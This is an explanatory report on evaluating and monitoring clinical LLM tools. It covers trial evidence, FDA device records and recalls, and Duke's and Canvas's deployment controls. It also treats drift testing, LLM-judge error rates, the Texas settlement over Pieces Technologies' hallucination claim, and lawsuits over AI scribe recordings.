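Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Experts read 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and judged 92% of them safe or mostly safe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6%.

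*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 consultations from 2024, when an earlier version of the tool was in use. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%), and clinicians carried at least part of it into the final record in 67 of them. The advice also fully removed a risk from the clinician's first note in 118 consultations. Comparing these figures with the trial's does not establish that the newer version was safer, because the two reviews sampled different consultations, and both the model release and the screen design had changed.

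The trial also shows how quickly such evidence goes out of date. It appeared on 26 June 2026, four weeks before OpenAI planned to shut down several GPT-4o models.

### Trials behind authorised devices

Few devices on the US market have been through a trial of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They took trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries, looked them up in the US trial registry and searched for publications.

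| Stage | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

Four of the 34 trials looked back at existing data. Most of the rest measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome, and about three-quarters enrolled 500 people or fewer.

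The true numbers are probably higher, because some FDA summaries were inaccessible and the method misses trials that makers ran later and never added to the summaries. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes, the share would be only about 2%. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare AI devices with other devices, so the figures do not show that AI devices are unusual. Because radiology products make up 78% of the list, it offers little evidence about generative tools. A hospital can still conclude that FDA authorisation rarely comes with evidence that patients did better.

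### Duke's record-search platform

Scout answers a question about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. Between September 2025 and August 2026, 2,635 people at Duke used it for 80,465 tasks on 37,002 patient records. Duke began with the trial and a group of invited users, then ran a security review from January to April 2026. On 9 July it opened Scout to 8,306 clinician accounts, but required each user to take a course of about 11 minutes first.

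Duke approves saved tasks in stages. Before sharing a task with up to about five people, a local team must find more than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five cases. With five cases scored pass or fail, all five must pass, since four would be only 80%. A perfect result on five cases is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. The next stage requires at least 30 runs, which lowers that limit to about 10% if every run succeeds. Duke describes these thresholds as pragmatic, and nobody has validated them independently. Tasks approved for the whole health system get continuing automated fact-checks, comparisons across cases and audits by an LLM judge, and serious findings go to a governance committee.

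Saved tasks made up 19% of Scout's use. In the other 81%, people typed or pasted their own instructions, which never pass through the stages. For most answers, the main safeguard is therefore users opening the citations.

Clinicians found the most instructive fault by reading outputs. In April 2026, while testing a task that writes discharge summaries, they noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could see the mistake. No affected summary reached a patient's chart. Duke changed the task so that it copies medication details word for word and never calculates a dose, and later added the same rule to Scout's general instructions. The fictional hospital could add that rule to its own discharge assistant at no cost.

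In May the team found a rarer fault. A search component could fail partway through a task, after Scout had checked that evidence existed, so the model could have written an answer without evidence. The check now runs immediately before the answer, and two automatic tests confirm this before every deployment.

Duke logs each run of a saved task with its response, citations, cost, response time and any feedback. If someone finds a defect, the team can look up who received affected answers. The logs also let staff rerun old cases after a model change, but the Duke paper gives no results from such a rerun. Duke did not keep a complete record of incidents, so there is no error rate for the 80,465 tasks. The trial only partly makes up for this. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found no invented content, but the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 1.6%.

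### Hyperscribe's gated updates

Duke's strongest control is over who may use a task, while the company Canvas Medical mainly controls changes to the software. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written in part by Canvas Medical employees, describes Hyperscribe, an agent that turns a recorded consultation into structured chart entries such as a diagnosis or a prescription.

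Canvas built a test set of 823 consultations, 736 of them real. For each one, two clinicians separately compared several of Hyperscribe's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric, a weighted list of what a good note should contain. The team kept a rubric only if an LLM judge, scoring each note three times, always ranked the clinician's best note above the worst. Each new version of Hyperscribe then writes ten notes per consultation, half with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's, and the judge scores them all before the version can go live. The clinicians spent 919 hours on the work, and each new version now costs about $3,600 to test.

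| Change tested | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Separate analysis of each note section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer foundation models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of engineering barely changed the median, and then an update of the foundation models raised it by 11 points. Few other measurements isolate the effect of a new model version on a clinical tool so clearly. The drawback of pinning a model is that a hospital that refused this update would have kept the weaker notes.

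The scores are limited because the selection rule favours criteria that the judge can apply, and clinicians said that treatment plans were hard to capture in a rubric. Scores also remained widely spread after the update, so some notes still did very badly. The median can rise even when a new error affects a small group of patients, so someone has to read the notes that got worse.

Between September and December 2025, clinicians sent 107 comments from live use of Hyperscribe. The share that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. In one case, Hyperscribe recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The team traced the fault to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and changed the speech-recognition supplier, and such complaints became rare. Users also reported that they could not stop a paused recording.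 The rubrics could not detect this fault because they score only the finished note.

Shah and colleagues do not relate the comments to the number of notes written, so the fall from 79% to 30% does not show that the error rate fell. People who had stopped using the tool would also have stopped complaining. The paper lists contamination of one patient's data with another's, from an unclear cause, among the problems that needed longer investigation. The hospital's release criteria require the discharge assistant to be switched off after a single confirmed case of this kind.

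The published failure rate covers only technical errors, such as output in the wrong format, and doesn't measure clinical mistakes such as a wrong dose in a finished note. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one technical error. Automatic retries fixed most of these errors, and 99.6% of attempts finished.

### Clinicians' feedback and edits

User feedback can reveal what kinds of errors a tool makes, but it is a poor measure of how often they occur. In the Belgian pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), and 22 of those ratings were negative. One complaint about a missing result led the team to pathology reports that the search software had not indexed correctly, a fault that would have affected many patients. Ratings became even scarcer after the hospital opened the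 assistant to everyone, although 1,028 people went on to use it, so a lack of feedback is not evidence that a tool works well.

Clinicians are also unreliable judges of how much a tool helps them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most said that a scribe saved them hours a week outside clinic, while the software's records showed 13.6 fewer minutes a day spent on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures cover somewhat different groups and tasks, but the gap is large.

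Doctors' edits can be tracked without anyone having to volunteer feedback. The hospital can compare each draft with the signed summary and count the medicines, doses and follow-up dates that the doctor changed. A sudden rise in corrected doses is a strong sign of a problem. A low number is ambiguous because doctors may have missed errors, as they did at NYU Langone, so the weekly review should include summaries that doctors signed quickly and without changes.

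### Noticing that the supplier has changed the model

The simplest protection is to pin a version, so the hospital's requests go to one dated release and not to a general name that the supplier can redirect. The Belgian hospital goes further and runs an open model, Qwen3, on its own server, so the model changes only when the hospital changes it. Staff first try a new model on exam questions and internal tasks, then volunteer doctors use it for a fixed period before everyone else gets it. The server cost $400,000, although the hospital's team thinks smaller models could run on equipment costing under $50,000.

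Hospitals that buy a finished product often cannot keep it at a fixed version. The Wisconsin researchers neither controlled Abridge's updates nor received notice of them, so they monitored the effects. Over rolling two-week periods, they compared changes in time and usage between notes written with the scribe and notes written without it, and investigated any significant gap. This method can reveal a disruptive update, but not one that makes notes less accurate without slowing the work.

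Monitoring needs to check the content of notes separately from time and usage. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that a change to the note template cut the accuracy of diagnosis codes from 79% to 35% in an early phase at Wisconsin. Audits of the codes measured the drop, but the drift measures covered only time and usage. Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained the users. The model had not caused the problem, so a hospital that watched only for new model versions would have missed it.

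For the discharge assistant, a scheduled test could work as follows:

1. Keep the 60 discharges from the repeated runs before release, list their medicines, allergies and follow-up dates, and do not let staff use them to adjust the prompts.
2. Rerun the set every week with the same settings, and compare the facts in the drafts.
3. If a fact goes missing more often than it did before release, ask the supplier what changed and have a doctor read the affected drafts.

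If a new version introduces an error in 5% of cases, a set of 60 cases has a 95% chance of containing at least one. For an error in 1% of cases, the chance is only 45%. The set must also resemble current patients, so the hospital should add recent discharges from time to time and record which version of the set each result came from. The FDA has similarly proposed repeating baseline tests after a change.

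### What an LLM judge gets wrong

Doctors cannot read every summary twice, so a hospital may use an LLM judge to screen them. Suppose 2% of summaries contain a serious error. The judge catches 90% of the bad summaries (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the good ones (its specificity). The table shows the results for 10,000 summaries.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 with a serious error | 180 | 20 |
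| 9,800 without one | 490 | 9,310 |

The judge flags 670 summaries, or 6.7%, and 180 of those (27%) contain a real error. As with the privacy attacks, most flags are false because true cases are rare. A dashboard that reported the flag rate as the error rate would overstate the true error rate more than threefold.

The flag rate also rises only slightly when serious errors become more common. If they doubled to 4%, flags would rise from 6.7% to 8.4%. If errors stayed at 2% but the judge became slightly stricter and its specificity fell to 93%, flags would rise to 8.7%. The hospital could not tell from the flags alone which had happened. It should therefore pin the judge's version as well, and regularly give it some summaries that doctors have already checked. Duke has people confirm the judge's findings before anyone reports them as fact.

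### How long a rise in errors stays hidden

Suppose an update raises the rate of serious errors from 1% to 3%. Reviewers read 50 random discharge summaries a week and raise the alarm if they find at least four errors. At a rate of 3%, the chance of that is about 6.3% each week, so the alarm takes about 16 weeks on average (1 ÷ 0.063). A hospital that discharges 500 patients a week would send out about 160 extra faulty summaries in that time.

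| Weekly review | Alarm | Average wait after the rise to 3% | False alarms while the rate is still 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 summaries | 4 errors in a week | 16 weeks | One in 12 years |
| 50 summaries | 3 errors in a week | 5 weeks | One in 17 months |
| 50 summaries, totalled every four weeks | 6 errors in four weeks | 7 weeks | One in 5 years |
| 500 summaries | 13 errors in a week | Under 2 weeks | One in 10 years |

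With only 50 summaries a week, the hospital has to choose between detecting problems quickly and having few false alarms. An alarm at three errors looks like the better choice for a small team, since a false alarm every 17 months is a small burden if it leads to an afternoon of extra reading. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they miss some, the alarm will take longer to go off.

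The judge can make the larger sample practical by screening all 500 summaries, so that people read only those it flags, about 29 a week at an error rate of 1% and 38 at 3%. If the hospital counts only errors that people confirm, an alarm at 12 still goes off in under two weeks on average. People read less than in the 50-summary review, and detection is much faster. The judge may miss a new kind of error, so reviewers should also read a small random sample of the summaries it passes.

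### What records cannot show without a comparison group

A monitoring alarm can show that something has changed, but not whether the tool helps. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians, and among those in outpatient clinics the burnout rate fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study had no control group, so some of the fall could reflect a quieter month, enthusiasm for a new tool, or clinicians who signed up when they felt at their worst and would have recovered anyway.

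Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at the same institutions. The comparison can account for events that affected everyone, such as a new version of the record software, but it was not randomised, and people who choose a scribe may differ from those who do not. A review of 13 scribe studies, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated two randomised trials as the best evidence and concluded that the next study could plausibly find no effect on burnout.

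Harm is just as hard to attribute to a tool. Among the Kenyan patients, 2.2% of those with the tool had a poor outcome, as did about 2.0% of those without it. Nobody could have known the second rate from the first alone. Changes in readmissions after the discharge assistant arrives are also hard to attribute to it, because readmissions rise and fall with the season, the mix of patients and the number of free beds.

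The hospital can get a fair comparison with little extra effort if it plans one before launch. It will probably introduce the assistant ward by ward anyway, so it could randomize the order, much as the Wisconsin team did with its three waves of practitioners. It could then compare wards that have started with those still waiting. With only a few wards, estimates of rare harms would be imprecise, but the comparison could show whether summaries reach family doctors sooner, which is why the hospital bought the tool.

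## Incident reports, recalls and enforcement cases

Monitoring finds the problems a hospital has decided to look for. Other failures come to light only if somebody notices and reports them. Suppose the discharge assistant leaves the retired vet's new kidney medicine out of her summary. The ward doctor signs it, her family doctor never renews the prescription, and a month later she is back in hospital. Several reporting channels exist for such events, but only some cover a tool that is not a medical device.

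| Channel | What starts it | Does it cover a drafting tool outside device law? |
|---|---|---|
| Device adverse-event report | A death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | No duty to report |
| Recall | The maker corrects or withdraws a device | No; the supplier can change the tool in an ordinary update |
| Hospital incident system | A member of staff files a report | Yes, if staff connect the error with the tool |
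| Breach notice | Patient information reaches someone who should not have it | Yes, but a missing medicine is not a breach |
| Lawsuit | A patient suspects a wrong and finds a lawyer | Yes |
| Regulator's inquiry | A complaint, a press report or a doubtful advertisement | Yes, under consumer or privacy law |

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the US rules on device reports. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA's system, generally within 30 days, or within five if the public needs urgent protection. A manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If the assistant were a device, the missing medicine could well count as such a malfunction.

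For a tool that medical device law doesn't cover, the hospital's own incident system is usually the only routine way to report problems. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that over 95% of the adverse events documented in medical records never reach official reports. Errors in generated text are also harder to report, because the patient's family doctor sees a signed summary and may not know that software drafted it.

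### What the device records contain

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so one fault can produce several. Makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost function. At the end of the study, 108 events were still unresolved.

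About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This is partly because a device cleared in 2023 had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. The survival figures allow for this and still show an early peak. Makers recalled 3.4% of devices in the first year and about 1.5% a year over the next two.

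Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The most common reported problem was use that differed from what the maker expected (12 devices), followed by software operation (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so many recalls may have had little to do with AI.

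The two studies differ on whether clinical testing before launch prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found 2.8 times the odds of recall among devices without reported validation. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in raw recall rates (7.8% without a clinical study, 2.6% with one), but most of it disappeared after adjustment. Their clearest adjusted estimate was a 39% higher risk for devices with missing study information, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 252% higher. They treated an 80% probability of higher risk as evidence, a lenient threshold. A link is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

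Adverse-event reports are a poor early warning of recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching entry in either the FDA's reports or the safety notices of 18 European countries. The researchers searched by manufacturer and device name, so they may have missed some entries.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices, and 91% described malfunctions. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, account for 594 of the reports. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its breakdown attributes only 82% to the four largest product types, so the lower figure is safer to use. Only two reports recorded a death, and in both cases the family gave no indication that the device was to blame. The reports often lack detail. None gave the location of the event,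 and 73% did not show whether a health professional had filed them.

The form also suits broken hardware better than a model that works less well for one group of patients or gets worse as the patient population changes, because there is no obvious "malfunction" to report. An earlier analysis of 266 reports, cited in *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), found actual harm in 16%, effects on the delivery of care in 9% and near misses in 4%.

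None of the three main studies counts generative models separately, and the number is probably close to zero. Their data end between 2023 and November 2024, before the FDA cleared UpDoc, and most authorised AI devices read medical images. Most generative tools in hospitals draft documents, so they don't appear in these databases. Lee and colleagues also excluded software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and a supplier would normally fix a language model with such an update. The lack of recalls for generative tools is not evidence that they are safe.

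### Pieces Technologies and its advertised error rate

The clearest enforcement case involves a product very similar to the fictional hospital's. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises inpatients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General announced an agreement with the company over its advertising. Pieces had claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is content that the model invents. The state's investigators found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and possibly deceptive.

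Texas used its consumer-protection law, so it did not matter whether the software was a medical device. According to Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Pieces must explain its accuracy figures clearly, disclose known or foreseeable harms and misuses, and make no unsubstantiated claims. These duties run through 2029, and the state will periodically check compliance. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company may have an outside auditor substantiate its figures instead of disclosing what they mean.

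Pieces denies wrongdoing. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the agreement carries no financial penalty and that the company said the state's press release misrepresented it. Alder, editor of *The HIPAA Journal*, quotes the company's further argument that the agreement never mentions product safety and that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations. The lack of a common scale is a fair point, but it is also a reason not to advertise such a precise figure. The attorney general published no corrected rate and named no injured patient, so the case concerns an advertising claim, not a known clinical error.

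Two of the five checkpoints could have caught the problem. The first is the planning-stage review of the supplier's answers, where a committee could have asked whether the 100,000 were summaries, sentences or single facts, who counted the errors and how many outputs they read. If the unit was a summary, then by the rule of three, supporting the claim would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. At five minutes each, one full-time reviewer would need over 12 years to check them.

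Second, a hospital can test the claimed rate before release. Reading 300 summaries cannot confirm a rate of 1 severe invention in 100,000, but a single confirmed case would be strong evidence against it, because the chance of finding at least one would be about 0.3% if the claim were true.

Published measurements should also have raised doubts about the Pieces figure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of generated notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those inventions significant, which is roughly 650 significant inventions per 100,000 sentences. The tools and severity scales differ, so this does not prove the Pieces figure wrong, but a supplier claiming a rate hundreds of times lower should be able to show how it achieves that.

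### Lawsuits over recorded consultations

Patients have sued several US health systems over AI scribes, mostly about consent to recording rather than errors in care. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (De Marco, 2025) describes a proposed class action in San Diego. A patient alleges that he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his July 2025 appointment, and that the notes falsely stated he had been told and had consented. According to the complaint, the scribe, Abridge, inserted such statements automatically. Sharp declined to comment on the pending case.

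Further suits followed in 2026:

- Hughes, in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, reports a federal suit filed on 8 April, also over Abridge. The patients allege that they had no clear notice, and they cite two California privacy laws and the Federal Wiretap Act.
- A Pennsylvania suit claims that AI recording by care providers violates the state's wiretapping law, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*.
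- A parent is suing Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, alleging that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, as Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*.

If the allegation about Sharp's notes is true, a simple test before release would have exposed the fault. Two colleagues could act out a consultation in which nobody mentions recording, and a reviewer could check whether the draft note contains a consent statement. Planning could have prevented the fault altogether by having the clinician record consent in a time-stamped checkbox and barring the model from writing that statement. The clinician who signed the note was the last check, and a routine sentence at the end of a long draft is easy to miss.

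The Dayton allegation concerns the adaptation checkpoint, where a hospital decides whether a supplier may train on its patients' data. The hospital's logs can show which recordings it sent but not what the supplier did with them, so an investigator would need the supplier's training records. A patient can also agree to a recording without agreeing to its use in product development, and a single consent line in a chart may not show which the patient accepted.

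Patients may struggle to get the evidence themselves. In one of the first US rulings on the question, a Washington judge held that exam-room audio is administrative, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and that patients have no right to it (AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*). Audio can also be deleted quickly. According to the San Diego complaint, the clinic told the patient that his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

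Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that there were no publicly known malpractice cases over errors in AI-written notes as of September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer whom Brady interviewed, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, including those drafted by AI.

### Errors that doctors caught in time

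Medical journals sometimes report near misses. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) describes an AI scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. It rendered nebivolol, a heart medicine, as a remark that the patient was having no fun. One draft cardiology note included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after the patient had described past cancer treatment.

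The doctors caught these errors at the last checkpoint, when they read the drafts. Earlier checks could also have helped. Software could compare the medicines in each draft with those in the patient's record and flag any that are missing, and a rule could block advice that the doctor never spoke. Tests before release could include recordings of similar-sounding drug names in the clinic's language.

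These examples are probably a misleading sample, because people notice absurd errors first. If a scribe wrote 5 mg of nebivolol instead of 2.5 mg, the sentence would look normal, and a doctor who missed the error would not report it.

### What the log has to hold

Reconstruction means working out, after an incident, which part of the system failed. In the case of the vet's missing medicine, an investigator traces the prescription from the chart to the summary her family doctor received.

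| What the log holds | What the investigator checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved records, with the version of each | Was the new prescription among the documents fetched? | The search failed, or nobody had entered the prescription yet |
| Prompt, including the hospital's instructions | Did the instructions ask for every medicine started on the ward? | The instructions need rewriting |
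| Output (the full draft) | Did the draft list the medicine? | The model left it out |
| Clinician's edit (the signed text, with the times of opening and signing) | Did the signed summary still list it? | The doctor deleted it, or did not restore it |
| Model version and settings | Did the same version make this error before? | An update may have introduced it |

Without the assistant's draft, an investigator cannot tell whether the model left out the medicine or a doctor deleted it. If the signed summary lists the medicine, the fault lies outside the assistant, perhaps in the software that sends letters to family doctors.

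The investigator should then rerun the request several times on the same model version. If six of 20 runs omit the medicine, the fault is common and other patients are probably affected. The log can identify other summaries written with the same version and instructions. If no run omits it, the fault may be rare, though 20 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 14%. Reruns are impossible once the supplier has retired the version.

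How long a hospital keeps its logs matters as much as which fields they record. The vet's readmission came a month after her discharge, and a legal claim could take years. A hospital that deletes full prompts after a short period should freeze all the records for a patient as soon as anyone complains, and require its suppliers to do the same. The log should also count every draft the assistant produces, including the uneventful ones, so that harms and near misses can be tracked per exposure, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend.

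### Why a count of cases is not a rate

Even a complete reconstruction explains only one event. Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of uses, and public records supply neither reliably. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that the FDA's adverse-event database cannot show how common any type of event is, because many events go unreported. Babic and colleagues add that a maker with many reports may simply be more diligent about filing them. Similarly, if one ward files nine reports on the discharge assistant and another files three, the first may have worse drafts or staff who report problems more diligently.

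Lawsuits are skewed differently, because they cluster where a law gives patients a claim. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. A medicine missing from an AI-written note is harder to discover and prove than a recording made without consent, so the number of suits is no guide to which problem harms more people.

A hospital can estimate how many serious errors its incident system misses. Reviewers compare a random sample of last year's summaries with the charts, then check how many of the serious errors they find also appear in the incident system. If they find 26 and staff had reported two, the system captures about one serious error in 13, though with so few matches the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 25%.
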